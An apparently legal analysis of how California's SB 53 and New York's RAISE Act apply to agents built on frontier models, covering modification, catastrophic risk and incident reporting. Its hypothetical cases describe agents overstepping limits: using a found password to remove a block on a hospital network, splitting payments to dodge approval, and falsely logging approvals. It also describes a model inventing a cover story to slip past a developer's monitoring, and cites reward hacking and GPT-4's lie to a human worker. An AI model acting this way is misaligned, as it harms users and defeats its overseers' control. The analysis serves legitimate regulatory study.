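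### Does the original developer answer for a modified version?

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The Out of Control newsletter article *More on SB 53* argues that this could make the original developer responsible for an unrelated company's changes. It proposes adding one sentence to rule that out, but the enacted text has no such sentence.

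The danger seems small when the modifier works on its own. If Larkfield published its model's weights and Tiller tuned a copy on rented chips, Tiller would be making the new version available to Dorsey. Larkfield would have deployed only the original. The duty applies to a frontier developer that is deploying something, and Larkfield does not seem to be deploying a version it has never seen.

The answer is less clear when Tiller uses a fine-tuning service. Tiller uploads its examples, Larkfield's computers adjust the parameters, and Larkfield stores the new version and gives Tiller access to it. Larkfield could be deploying a modified version of its own model, and would owe a new report if the change were substantial. Neither act defines "substantially modified". A large developer's published framework must explain how the company decides when a modification is big enough to require a new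 report, so Larkfield can set its own criteria, within reason.

The same service makes it harder to say who "used" the computing. Tiller ordered and paid for the training, while Larkfield owned the chips and ran the software. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider and controls the training surely uses them, because otherwise most laboratories would fall outside the law. A fine-tuning service gives the customer much less control. For a job of 10^22 operations, this question makes no difference on the narrow reading, because Tiller is far below the threshold either way.

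### Distillation

Tiller could also train a smaller model on the larger one's answers. Suppose Larkfield's model writes 20 billion tokens of freight negotiations, and Tiller uses them to train an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The training takes 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^10 = 3.6 × 10^21 operations, and generating the text takes another 2 × 10^22. Neither act specifies whether the operations used to generate the text count, but even if they do, the total is less than one four-thousandth of the threshold.

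Larkfield's original training should not count here even on the broad reading, because Tiller has modified the small model and Larkfield's model is only the source of the text.

New York's original act covered distilled models only if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to JD Supra, and it imposed duties only on "large developers". At $3 per chip-hour, $5 million would buy about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the current threshold. The legislature later dropped the clause on distilled models, so it is difficult to argue that the present text implicitly covers distillation.

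### Agent companies that train on open-weight models

Some agent builders already do far more than light tuning. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding agent, released the model Composer 2. Cursor built it by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, largely with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote at the time that about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

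That fraction allows a rough estimate of the computing used to train Composer 2. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, and Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10^24 operations. Cursor's share would be three times that, about 1.8 × 10^25, for a total of 2.4 × 10^25. That total is about a quarter of the threshold, so Composer 2 is probably below it on both readings. On the narrow reading, Cursor would become a frontier developer if it used about six times as much of its own computing on a later model. It would then probably count as a large frontier developer, since it reported in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion.

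Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also built its SWE-1.5 model, released in October 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to an open-weight base model that it did not name. Cognition said it trained SWE-1.5 on a cluster of thousands of Nvidia GB200 chips but did not say how many operations the training took. At 30% of peak speed, 4,000 of these chips would have needed about fourteen months to reach 10^26 operations, so SWE-1.5 was very likely below the threshold too.

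### The European one-third rule

The European Union has an express test for companies like these. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model in the EU's most heavily regulated class, the threshold is 10^25 operations, so a third is about 3.3 × 10^24.

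The light tuner in the table is far below the EU's one-third threshold. The heavy trainer exceeds it, since 3 × 10^25 is 37.5% of 8 × 10^25, so a company would be responsible under the EU rules but none would be under the narrow reading of the American laws. By Robinson's figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original model. That is well over the EU threshold, though Cursor's model is probably outside both American laws.

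The European test is sometimes more lenient than the state laws. A builder that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to modify a model trained with 10^27 would be a frontier developer in California and New York. Under the Commission's test, it would normally not become the provider, because it would have added only 12% to the original computing. The one-third figure only indicates how the Commission interprets the AI Act, and the EU's courts could disagree.

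### New York's penalty for "any person"

A builder or deployer that never changes a model's parameters may still worry about New York's $1,000-a-day penalty for failing to register. Section 1428(1) requires only large frontier developers to register, but the penalty in section 1428(5) is for "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" without a current filing.

The argument for including Dorsey has some merit. Courts often presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words, and the two subdivisions use different words. The act defines neither "operate" nor "large frontier model". The latter most naturally means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and Larkfield's model would qualify.

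Most of the section, however, makes sense only for developers. The filing must identify "the large frontier developer", its owners and its contacts, so Dorsey would have nothing to enter on the form. The other two grounds for a penalty are giving false information in a filing and failing to pay a share of the scheme's costs, which the state charges only to large frontier developers. Davis Polk describes the state office as enforcing certain provisions against large frontier developers and doesn't mention their customers. According to Bot Mutiny, the state's announcement of the registration portal also says it is for large frontier AI developers.

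Applying the penalty to everyone who uses such a model would also have strange results. A bakery in Albany that answered its email with a chatbot could owe $1,000 a day, even though the act imposes no other duties on it.

Careless drafting more likely explains the wording. The codified section on Public.Law refers to "such owner" in places where it must mean the developer. Subdivision 5 also covers operating a model "in part" in New York, while subdivision 1 has "in whole or in part". Read literally, the penalty would not apply to a company that operated its model entirely within the state, which nobody can have intended. "Any person" may still have a limited effect, such as covering a subsidiary through which a large developer runs its model in New York.

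Dorsey's position would be weakest if Larkfield failed to register. Dorsey would then be using a large frontier model with no current filing, which comes close to the literal words of subdivision 5. Even so, Larkfield would be the company that failed to make a required filing. Dorsey could make that argument at the hearing required before any penalty, and it can check Larkfield's status beforehand on the state's published list.

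## Which harms done by agents count as catastrophic risk?

Tiller and Dorsey have no duties under either act, so harm done by their agents matters only where it affects Larkfield's duties. Most of those duties concern "catastrophic risk". Larkfield's framework must explain how the company manages this risk, and harm that results from it is one of the four kinds of incident a developer must report. A customer's agent can create a catastrophic risk, but most of the damage agents do is too small or of the wrong kind to qualify.

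The definition has the same wording in the texts from the California Legislature and the New York State Senate. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from a frontier developer's developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. That activity must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

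- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

A risk must meet both the harm threshold and one of the conduct tests, so the law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes the definition as covering a "narrow set" of risks. The Future of Privacy Forum instead puts the amount of harm and the kinds of conduct in one list joined by "or", so that either would be enough. Under that wording, Dorsey's agent would create a catastrophic risk by breaking into a trucking company's booking system to get one delivery slot.

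### How a customer's agent comes within the definition

The definition of catastrophic risk can cover harm done by a customer's agent because it includes harm that a developer's "deployment" of its model contributes to, though it doesn't mention customers or agents. Larkfield deploys its model, in the statutory sense, by letting Tiller combine it with a scaffold, and that deployment can contribute to harm that Dorsey's agent later does.

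The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shortens the four activities to the developer's "use" of a model, so a reader could miss the wider reading. The rest of the definition supports that reading. It excludes some harm that a model causes in combination with other software, which would be unnecessary if such harm never counted. It also mentions a model's "user" separately from its developer.

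The New York governor's memo approving the original act also suggests that the governor expected some reports about other companies' versions of a model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the memo allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated company modified, though the final act has no such sentence.

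"Storage" probably covers theft. If thieves copied the model from Larkfield's servers and built an agent on it, Larkfield's storage of the model could have contributed to the harm, even though Larkfield had not deployed anything to them.

Neither act defines "foreseeable". In negligence law, harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated its general kind, even if not the details. If courts borrow that meaning, the harm could be foreseeable even if Larkfield had never heard of Dorsey. It would probably be enough that Larkfield knew customers were giving passwords and payment accounts to its model, and that its own tests had shown the model could break into computer systems.

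The acts also don't define "material" or set a minimum probability. A one-in-fifty chance of a billion-dollar loss is surely material and a one-in-a-billion chance surely isn't, but developers have to judge the cases in between for themselves. The developer's contribution must also be material, but it need not be the main cause, so Larkfield, Tiller and Dorsey could all materially contribute to the same disaster.

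### More than 50 people or $1 billion

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries would meet the casualty threshold. Injuries and property damage are counted separately, so an incident with 45 serious injuries and $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the gap below these figures. It gives the example of a computer breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, and places this below both thresholds. However, a state could argue that severe psychiatric harm to 51 of those users meets the injury threshold, because neither act defines "serious injury" and the definition of catastrophic risk omits the word "physical", which appears in the rule on 24-hour reports.

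The harm must be damage to property or loss of it. Property can be tangible or intangible, so data and software count as well as buildings. If an agent shuts down a retailer's website for a week, the cost of restoring corrupted files probably counts, but it is much less clear that lost sales do. A July 2025 draft referred to "rights in money or property", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final text no longer mentions money, but stolen money must still count as lost property because theft is one of the listed crimes.

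### What is a single incident?

Thousands of companies can run agents on the same model, and one flaw in that model could cause a similar loss at each of them. Whether those losses count together depends on what "single incident" means. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that neither act defines "incident", and lists how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments as an open problem.

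SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together, as Gomez and colleagues note. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes a "series of events" in its definition of an AI incident.

The July draft of California's SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the legislature later shortened this to "single incident". Courts often take such a deletion as a sign that lawmakers did not want the broader meaning. However, SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which could help California's attorney general in a close case.

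The RAISE Act has no such instruction. The drafting history may also carry less weight in New York, because lawmakers there aligned their act with California's finished law and may never have considered the deleted words. Still, in both states, the ordinary meaning of "single incident" favors counting each event separately.

### Cyberattacks and crimes without meaningful oversight

A chatbot that only writes text could help someone make a weapon, but a model needs tools to carry out a cyberattack or a theft, so this part of the definition mostly describes agents. According to the committee's analysis of the September 2025 draft, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it was included because frontier models can operate "with minimal or no human prompting" and so could commit crimes or evade control in ways that earlier technology could not.

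The July draft also covered a model that could "assist in" a cyberattack. Under the final wording, the model must engage in the attack itself. If Larkfield's model writes a virus and a person releases it, the model has only assisted.

The final wording may exclude some crimes that people commit with agents, because it refers to "human" oversight without requiring the human to be well-meaning. A criminal who directs an agent step by step through an attack on a power grid is supervising it closely, so the attack arguably falls outside this part of the definition, however much damage it does. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives large attacks on power grids and financial systems as examples of catastrophic risk, but they might not qualify if a person stayed in charge throughout. A state could reply that oversight is "meaningful" only if it guards against harm, but the committee's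 emphasis on models acting without human prompting makes that reply harder to accept.

"Cyberattack" is also undefined. For the listed crimes, the test is whether a human who did the same thing would be guilty. This avoids a dispute about whether software can commit a crime, but it leaves open how to establish an agent's intent. Murder requires malice, and theft generally requires an intention to take what belongs to someone else. A court might infer the equivalent from the agent's actions, or from the reasoning the model generated before acting.

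Most accidents will fall outside the list. If an agent misreads a chart and orders the wrong dose of a drug, that would not count as murder, because it would not be murder if a human did it. The list also leaves out manslaughter, arson and vandalism.

### Does one human approval count?

Suppose Tiller's product asks a manager at Dorsey to approve every booking. The manager approves a $900 delivery slot, not knowing that the agent will get it by breaking into the trucking company's system. The definition requires the *conduct* to lack meaningful oversight. The conduct here is the break-in, so the manager's approval of the booking should not count as meaningful oversight of it.

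The answer would change if the approval screen had shown that the agent was about to log in with a password it had found in an old email. The manager could then have stopped the break-in, and Larkfield would have a good argument that the oversight was meaningful.

A harder case is a manager who approves 400 requests a day at three seconds each, or 20 minutes of attention. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 53 does not address automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output) or operational fatigue. A court could use the word "meaningful" to disregard approvals that nobody really considered. But the final wording also requires a state to prove more than the July draft did. For the listed crimes, that draft required only "limited human intervention", which could describe an agent that asks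 for approval now and then. Under the final text, a state has to show that there was no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision.

California lawmakers have considered more precise wording elsewhere. A bill on state agencies that use AI in critical infrastructure would require a human to monitor the system and approve any plan or action it proposes, with some exceptions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Singapore's framework for AI agents is more selective, calling for human approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A court could use either as guidance, though neither is binding. An approval just before an irreversible step would be much better evidence of meaningful oversight than one given at the start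 of a long job.

### Evading the control of a developer or user

In the last kind of conduct, the model evades the control of its developer *or* its user, so an agent that gets around Dorsey's limits can qualify even if Larkfield can still shut it off. The conduct doesn't have to be a crime or occur without oversight.

Neither act defines "user". Tiller uses Larkfield's model by connecting to it, and Dorsey uses it through Tiller's product. Larkfield could argue that only Tiller counts as a user, because Dorsey has no contract with Larkfield and may not know whose model it is using. The better reading includes both, because Dorsey gives the agent its tasks and is the company most likely to notice when the agent stops following them. The dispute may seldom matter, because Tiller's scaffold usually enforces Dorsey's limits, so an agent that evades one company's control will often evade the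 other's.

"Control" is harder to define, and definitions vary widely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a narrow definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That is too narrow for the two acts, which refer to control by one developer or user. The California committee's September analysis describes loss of control much more broadly, as models operating harmfully "without the direct control of a human overseer". Read literally, that would cover almost any harm done by an agent that nobody was watching.

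The verb "evading" suggests something in between, in which the model gets around a limit that someone has set. Suppose Dorsey tells its agent to ask before spending more than $5,000. If the agent splits a $9,000 booking into two payments of $4,500 and makes them without asking, it has evaded the limit. If Dorsey had set no limit, the same payments might be a poor decision, but the agent would have had no control to evade.

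Simple malfunctions don't seem to qualify either. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists ways an agent that flags suspicious conversations could fail. In one, its designers made it focus on particular terms, which delays the response to a real threat. In another, the agent has developed a goal of its own. Both are dangerous, but only the second looks like the start of evasion, and the agent would still have to get around someone's control for it to count.

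### Harm in combination with other software

The definition excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Every agent combines a model with other software, so when a customer's agent causes harm, the exclusion protects the model's developer only if the model's contribution was not material.

Suppose the model correctly asks to pay a trucking company $900.00, and a bug in Tiller's scaffold drops the decimal point and pays $90,000. The model did nothing wrong, and the exclusion applies. (The sum is far too small for a catastrophic risk, but the reasoning would be the same for a billion dollars.)

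Suppose Dorsey asks for an earlier slot, and the model outputs a request to log in to the trucking company's system with someone else's password, which the scaffold carries out. Without the scaffold, the request would have remained harmless text, but the model selected the harmful action, so it materially contributed and the exclusion does not apply. The exclusion would still not apply if Tiller had written a check to block such logins and the check failed. Tiller's mistake would also have contributed, but the exclusion depends only on whether the model materially contributed.

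The most difficult cases involve a model that acts sensibly on false information. If the scaffold labels a company's live database as a test copy, the model may ask to delete it. The deletion would not have happened without that request, but a careful human engineer given the same label might also have deleted the database. A court could find that the model's contribution was not material. That finding would be less likely if the model had seen signs that the label was wrong, such as new customer orders arriving in the database.

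The exclusion adds to the main definition, which requires a material contribution from the developer's *activity*, by referring to the contribution of the *model*. Larkfield's deployment arguably contributed to the $90,000 payment, because Tiller could not have sold its product without a model. The exclusion makes clear that this kind of contribution is not enough for a harm to count as catastrophic risk.

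### The other exclusions

Risks from information that a model outputs do not count as catastrophic if the information is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion mainly concerns weapons. For example, a model does not create a catastrophic risk by repeating a chemistry textbook.

This exclusion should not apply when an agent finds published instructions for breaking into a type of server and follows them. The developer could argue that the model only output public information, since everything a language model produces is text, but the harm comes from the break-in. If the exclusion covered such cases, it would remove many of the cyberattacks that the definition expressly includes.

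The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If a federal agency lawfully used an agent in a military operation, the resulting risk would not count. The exclusion does not cover state agencies or private contractors acting on their own account.

Under a separate section of each act, a loss in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as damage to or loss of property. California's legislature added this exclusion and the ones for public information and federal activity when it narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's September analysis.

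### Four invented cases

In each of these cases, the agent runs on Larkfield's frontier model.

| What the agent does | Harm | Within the definition? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a warehouse company's database | $5 million | No | Too little damage |
| Gets around a security block and shuts down a hospital network | 60 people killed or seriously injured | Yes | Evades the user's control |
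| Bills customers for services they never received, at thousands of companies | $1.2 billion from 40,000 thefts | Probably not | Not a single incident |
| Sells shares so fast that the price collapses | $3 billion in share value | No | Equity losses don't count |

The database loss is half of one percent of the property threshold, so it would be far too small to count regardless of the agent's conduct, even if the company had told the agent never to delete anything. It could still be evidence of a larger risk. If the same command could have erased a storage system that held similar databases for 300 companies, one incident could have caused a loss of about $1.5 billion. Because the definition covers risks as well as harm that has already happened, Larkfield would have good reason to consider that possibility in its next assessment.

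**The hospital network.** A group of ten hospitals uses an agent to maintain its computers and has blocked the agent from restarting the main servers. When told to install an urgent update by midnight, the agent finds an administrator's password in a shared file, removes the block and restarts the servers. Patient records are unavailable for two days, and 60 patients die or suffer serious injuries because their treatment is delayed. The agent evaded a limit set by its user, the decision to do so came from the model, and the harm came from a single outage. If Larkfield's tests had already shown the model getting around security blocks, the risk was also foreseeable.

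The same 60 casualties would probably fall outside the definition if the agent had permission to restart the servers and chose a bad time. The agent would not have evaded anyone's control, a human who made that mistake would not have committed murder or assault, and an authorized restart is hard to call a cyberattack. The number of casualties could also be difficult to prove. Many of the patients were already very ill, and a state would need evidence that the shutdown, rather than the illness, killed or seriously injured at least 51 of them.

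In a hypothetical case, thousands of businesses tell their AI sales agents to meet a revenue target. Over a year, without anyone noticing, the agents send 40,000 false bills averaging $30,000 each. This looks like theft by false pretense with no meaningful oversight, and the total is above $1 billion. A state could argue that one flaw in one model caused all of it. But the thefts have different victims and happen at different companies on different days, and the text no longer includes "course of conduct", the phrase that would have fitted them best.

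The state's argument would be somewhat stronger if the agents had coordinated their billing, although the legislature also removed the word "scheme". It would be much stronger if one agent had broken into a single payment company and taken $30,000 from each of 40,000 accounts over a weekend. Most people would call that one incident, even though the losses and the number of victims would be the same.

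Suppose an investment fund's agent ignores a limit on how much it may sell and floods the market with one company's shares. The price collapses, and shareholders lose $3 billion. The agent evaded its user's control in a single incident, but none of the $3 billion counts as damage to or loss of property, because losses in the value of equity are excluded. The exclusion would not apply if the agent had instead moved $3 billion of shares out of their owners' accounts, because the owners would have lost the shares themselves, which are property. A collapse in bond prices would also fall outside the exclusion, because bonds are not equity, but a state would still have to persuade a court that a lower market price is "damage to, or loss of, property".

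## When is an agent's misbehavior a critical safety incident?

A frontier developer's duty to report critical safety incidents extends to every incident that concerns one of its frontier models, whoever was running the model. Trouble with Dorsey's agent can therefore oblige Larkfield to file a report. The trouble must fit one of four categories, which have the same wording in the texts from the California Legislature and the New York State Senate:

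- **Weights:** unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changing or copying of them, results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

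*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, and that every category except deception requires actual harm. California added this requirement to the categories on model weights and loss of control only in its final amendments, which inserted the words "death or bodily injury," according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

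Larkfield has nothing to report if Dorsey's agent deceives Dorsey and empties Dorsey's bank account. But it may have to report an incident in which the model deceives Larkfield to get around Larkfield's monitoring, even if nobody loses money.

### Stolen or altered weights

A customer's agent rarely has access to the model's weights. The model stays on Larkfield's servers, so a thief with Tiller's login could run it but not copy its weights. A trucking company that hid instructions in an email to trick the agent would not change the weights either.

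The category could still cover a customer's agent that broke into Larkfield's servers and copied the weights, because it doesn't specify who must gain access. It also doesn't specify where the weights must be. If an intruder altered a copy that Larkfield had licensed to a hospital company, causing the company's agent to recommend wrong doses, one injured patient would be enough to qualify.

Theft of a model's weights is less likely to qualify, because copying a file doesn't injure anyone. The theft isn't reportable under this category until someone is injured by what the thieves do next, which might be months later. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is stricter. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, as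 a reportable incident in its own right.

### A catastrophe that has happened

The second category is based on the definition of catastrophic risk, so a customer's agent can cause this kind of incident in the ways already described. The hypothetical hospital shutdown with 60 casualties would qualify.

The most natural reading is that a risk of more than 50 casualties materializes only when there are more than 50. Arnold and Llerena also treat 50 people and $1 billion as the harm that this category requires. If the same shutdown had seriously injured only 40 people, a state could still argue that the risk had materialized because the feared event happened.

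Another gap arises because a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable. Read literally, this means that a disaster no one could have anticipated is not a catastrophic risk that materialized. A state would still have good reason to want a report on such a disaster, and in California, the rule that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally would support requiring one.

Neither gap necessarily excuses Larkfield from reporting. The category on loss of control doesn't mention foreseeability and has a much lower casualty threshold.

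### Loss of control

A loss of control that injures one person is enough to qualify as a critical safety incident. This category requires only "bodily injury", which would include a broken wrist, while the definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury". No other category that a customer's agent is likely to meet has such a low harm threshold. Property damage doesn't count, so if an agent escaped everyone's control and destroyed $900 million of data without hurting anyone, the incident would fall outside this category. It would also fall below the $1 billion threshold.

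The exclusions from "catastrophic risk", such as the one for harm caused in combination with other software, don't apply here either, because they limit only that term. Larkfield would have to base its argument on the wording of the category itself. For example, if a bug in Tiller's scaffold sent a command that the model never generated, Larkfield could say that nobody had lost control of the *model*.

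Neither act defines "loss of control", and researchers don't agree on a meaning. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes three degrees of loss of control. The mildest, "deviation", covers harm without national consequences, and the most severe covers harm that is extreme and permanent.

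The choice of definition decides many ordinary cases. Suppose Dorsey tells its agent never to book a trip that keeps a driver at the wheel for more than 11 hours in a day. The agent books a 13-hour trip, and the driver falls asleep, crashes and breaks a wrist. There are several ways this could have happened:

| How the agent came to book the trip | Loss of control? |
|---|---|
| It misread a time zone and calculated the hours wrongly | Probably not |
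| It ignored the rule to meet a cost target | Arguable |
| It split the trip into two bookings so that Dorsey's software would not flag it | Probably |
| It rebooked the trip after a manager had canceled it | Very probably |

The International AI Safety Report's narrow definition would exclude all four cases, because Dorsey could still switch the agent off. But a category that covers a single broken wrist is probably not meant only for models that nobody can stop.

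If every error counted as a "loss of control", that phrase would add nothing to "causing death or bodily injury". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure they can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident, which assumes that some bugs don't qualify.

The agent that ignored the rule to save money is the hardest case. It exceeded Dorsey's instructions, but it didn't hide anything or resist an order to stop. California's legislative history gives some support for including it. Under the heading "Loss of control", the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The program drove in circles and hit other boats because that scored more points than finishing the race. It pursued its goal in a way its designers didn't want, but it didn't evade anyone. The committee then described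 models that do evade oversight, including GPT-4, which told a human worker that it was vision-impaired to get help passing a test meant to block bots.

The same argument is weaker in New York. SB 53's findings list loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI, along with hacking and biological attacks. The matching New York finding mentions only "catastrophic risks" without naming any.

Lawmakers didn't specify whose control must fail in the loss-of-control category. They did specify it in the definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to the control of the "frontier developer or user", and in the deception category, which refers only to the developer's controls. Since they left this category open, it should be enough that Dorsey lost control.

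Larkfield could reply that Dorsey only ever controlled an agent, and that Larkfield controlled the model throughout. This reply is not very convincing, because the acts elsewhere treat a user as someone whose control a model can evade, but it has some support outside the acts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) studies the problem from the developer's perspective. A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also make the developer's intentions decisive, because it defines a loss-of-control scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that the developer did not intend, according to Carrier Management (2026).

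The federal test could produce a different result when a customer misuses an agent. If Dorsey ordered the agent to ignore the 11-hour rule and it obeyed, Larkfield would not have intended the dangerous booking, so the federal definition could apply. Calling this a loss of control under the state acts would be odd, because the agent did what its user wanted.

Some researchers also use "loss of control" for a gradual process. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because competitors are doing so. Dorsey might stop checking its agent's bookings for either reason. This meaning fits the acts poorly. A company that chooses not to check has given up control rather than lost it, and both acts require the state's reporting form to include the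 date of the incident, which suggests a distinct event.

Loss of control must also *cause* the injury, which seems stricter than the "materially contribute" test for catastrophic risk. In the trucking example, Larkfield could argue that the trucking company accepted an unsafe trip and that the driver chose to continue while tired. That argument would be harder to make if an agent directly controlling a forklift ran over a worker's foot.

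Developers have little official help with these questions. The web page for California's reporting portal, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't explain what loss of control means. A report must include the reasons the incident qualifies, so Larkfield would have to decide for itself what the term means.

### Deceiving the developer

The fourth category requires no harm, but it covers only deception aimed at the frontier developer. Suppose Dorsey's agent needs a manager's approval for a $9,000 payment. It makes the payment without asking, then falsely logs that the manager approved. It has deceived Dorsey, and perhaps Tiller, which keeps the log. Neither company trained the model, so the category doesn't apply, regardless of the size of the payment.

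An agent that a customer is using can still deceive the developer. Everything that Dorsey's agent reads and writes passes through Larkfield's servers, where Larkfield can run software that looks for signs of hacking. Suppose the model is about to break into a trucking company's booking system, falsely describes the break-in as a security test that the company has authorized, and Larkfield's software lets it through. The model has subverted Larkfield's monitoring. It was working for Dorsey, but the category doesn't require the developer to be the one using the model.

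Several things could still keep this case outside the category:

- A person may have invented the cover story. If a Dorsey employee wrote it into the agent's instructions and the model merely repeated it, Larkfield could argue that the employee was the one using deceptive techniques.
- The monitoring may belong to someone else. If Larkfield's contract requires Tiller to run a safety filter, a state could call the filter one of Larkfield's controls. It would still have to show that the model used deception against Larkfield and not just against Tiller.
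- Larkfield may have no monitoring to subvert, for example if the customer runs its own copy of the model.

The exception for evaluations depends on the purpose of the exercise, not on who runs it. If Tiller built a fake shipping job to see whether the model would lie to Larkfield's software, the exception should apply. It would not apply to a real job that the model mistook for a test.

Deception is also hard to prove. Arnold and Llerena call it notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on an agent's intentions. A false cover story is fairly good evidence of deception, particularly if the model's recorded reasoning mentions the monitoring. If the model only split the break-in into small steps that each looked harmless, it might have been hiding the plan or just working in small steps.

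The last requirement, materially increased catastrophic risk, will probably exclude most cases involving customers. Arnold and Llerena thought it was the hardest requirement to meet when they applied the category to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. One disguised login at a trucking company is weak evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. The evidence would be much stronger if Larkfield found that the same cover story also got its model past the monitoring when the target was a power company.

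### The wider definition for whistleblowers

SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which protects certain employees of frontier developers, has its own definition of a critical safety incident. The definition uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model", so it includes models below the computing threshold. It also covers unauthorized access to weights that results in damage to or loss of property. If thieves copied the small Larkfield Mini and used it to wreck a retailer's files, that would be a critical safety incident under this chapter, but Larkfield would not have to report it.

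The chapter protects only "covered employees", those whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents, so the wider definition mainly affects who is protected. An engineer who guards the Mini's weights therefore qualifies, even if they never work on a frontier model.

The protection still applies only to disclosures about violations of the act or substantial dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, though reasonable cause to believe in either is enough. In this chapter, catastrophic risk also extends to all foundation models. This has practical consequences for incidents involving customers' agents:

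- If a runaway customer's agent injured someone and Larkfield illegally failed to report it, a covered employee could disclose the failure.
- If tests showed that agents built on the Mini could shut down hospital networks, a covered employee could disclose the danger, even though Larkfield has no duty to report incidents involving the Mini.
- If thieves used the Mini to damage one retailer's files, the chapter might not protect an employee who disclosed it. Larkfield would have broken no reporting duty, and the theft might not endanger anyone's health or safety.

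The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Cal OES and the press are not on the list. A large developer must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously within the company, and must update them monthly on its investigation. According to the California committee, late amendments removed contractors from the chapter's protection. An outside specialist Larkfield hired to test how customers' agents behave would therefore not be covered.

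The chapter gives employees of agent companies nothing new. They still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which, as Kodama and Chen explain, protects reports of violations of law. If an engineer at Tiller believed the company's agent was lawful but could cause a catastrophe, the general law would not protect a warning to the attorney general. SB 53 would protect a covered employee at Larkfield who gave a similar warning about Larkfield's own activities. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to this extra protection, arguing that existing law is clearer because it protects reports of illegal acts, while people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a substantial danger.

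### Common agent failures

The table applies the four reporting categories to failures by a customer's agent running on Larkfield's frontier model. In each row, we assume nobody gained unauthorized access to the model's weights and nobody was hurt, except in the injury row. "Only if Larkfield deceived" means the model must have used deception to subvert Larkfield's own controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

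| Failure | Weights | Catastrophe | Loss of control | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes $5 million of data | No | No | No | Only if Larkfield deceived |
| Leaks a customer's passwords | No | No, unless a catastrophe follows | No | Only if Larkfield deceived |
| Makes $90,000 of unauthorized purchases | No | No | No | Only if Larkfield deceived |
| Injures one person | No | No | Yes, if loss of control caused the injury | Only if Larkfield deceived |
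| Carries out a cyberattack that does $2 billion of property damage | No | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable and there was no meaningful human oversight | No | Only if Larkfield deceived |

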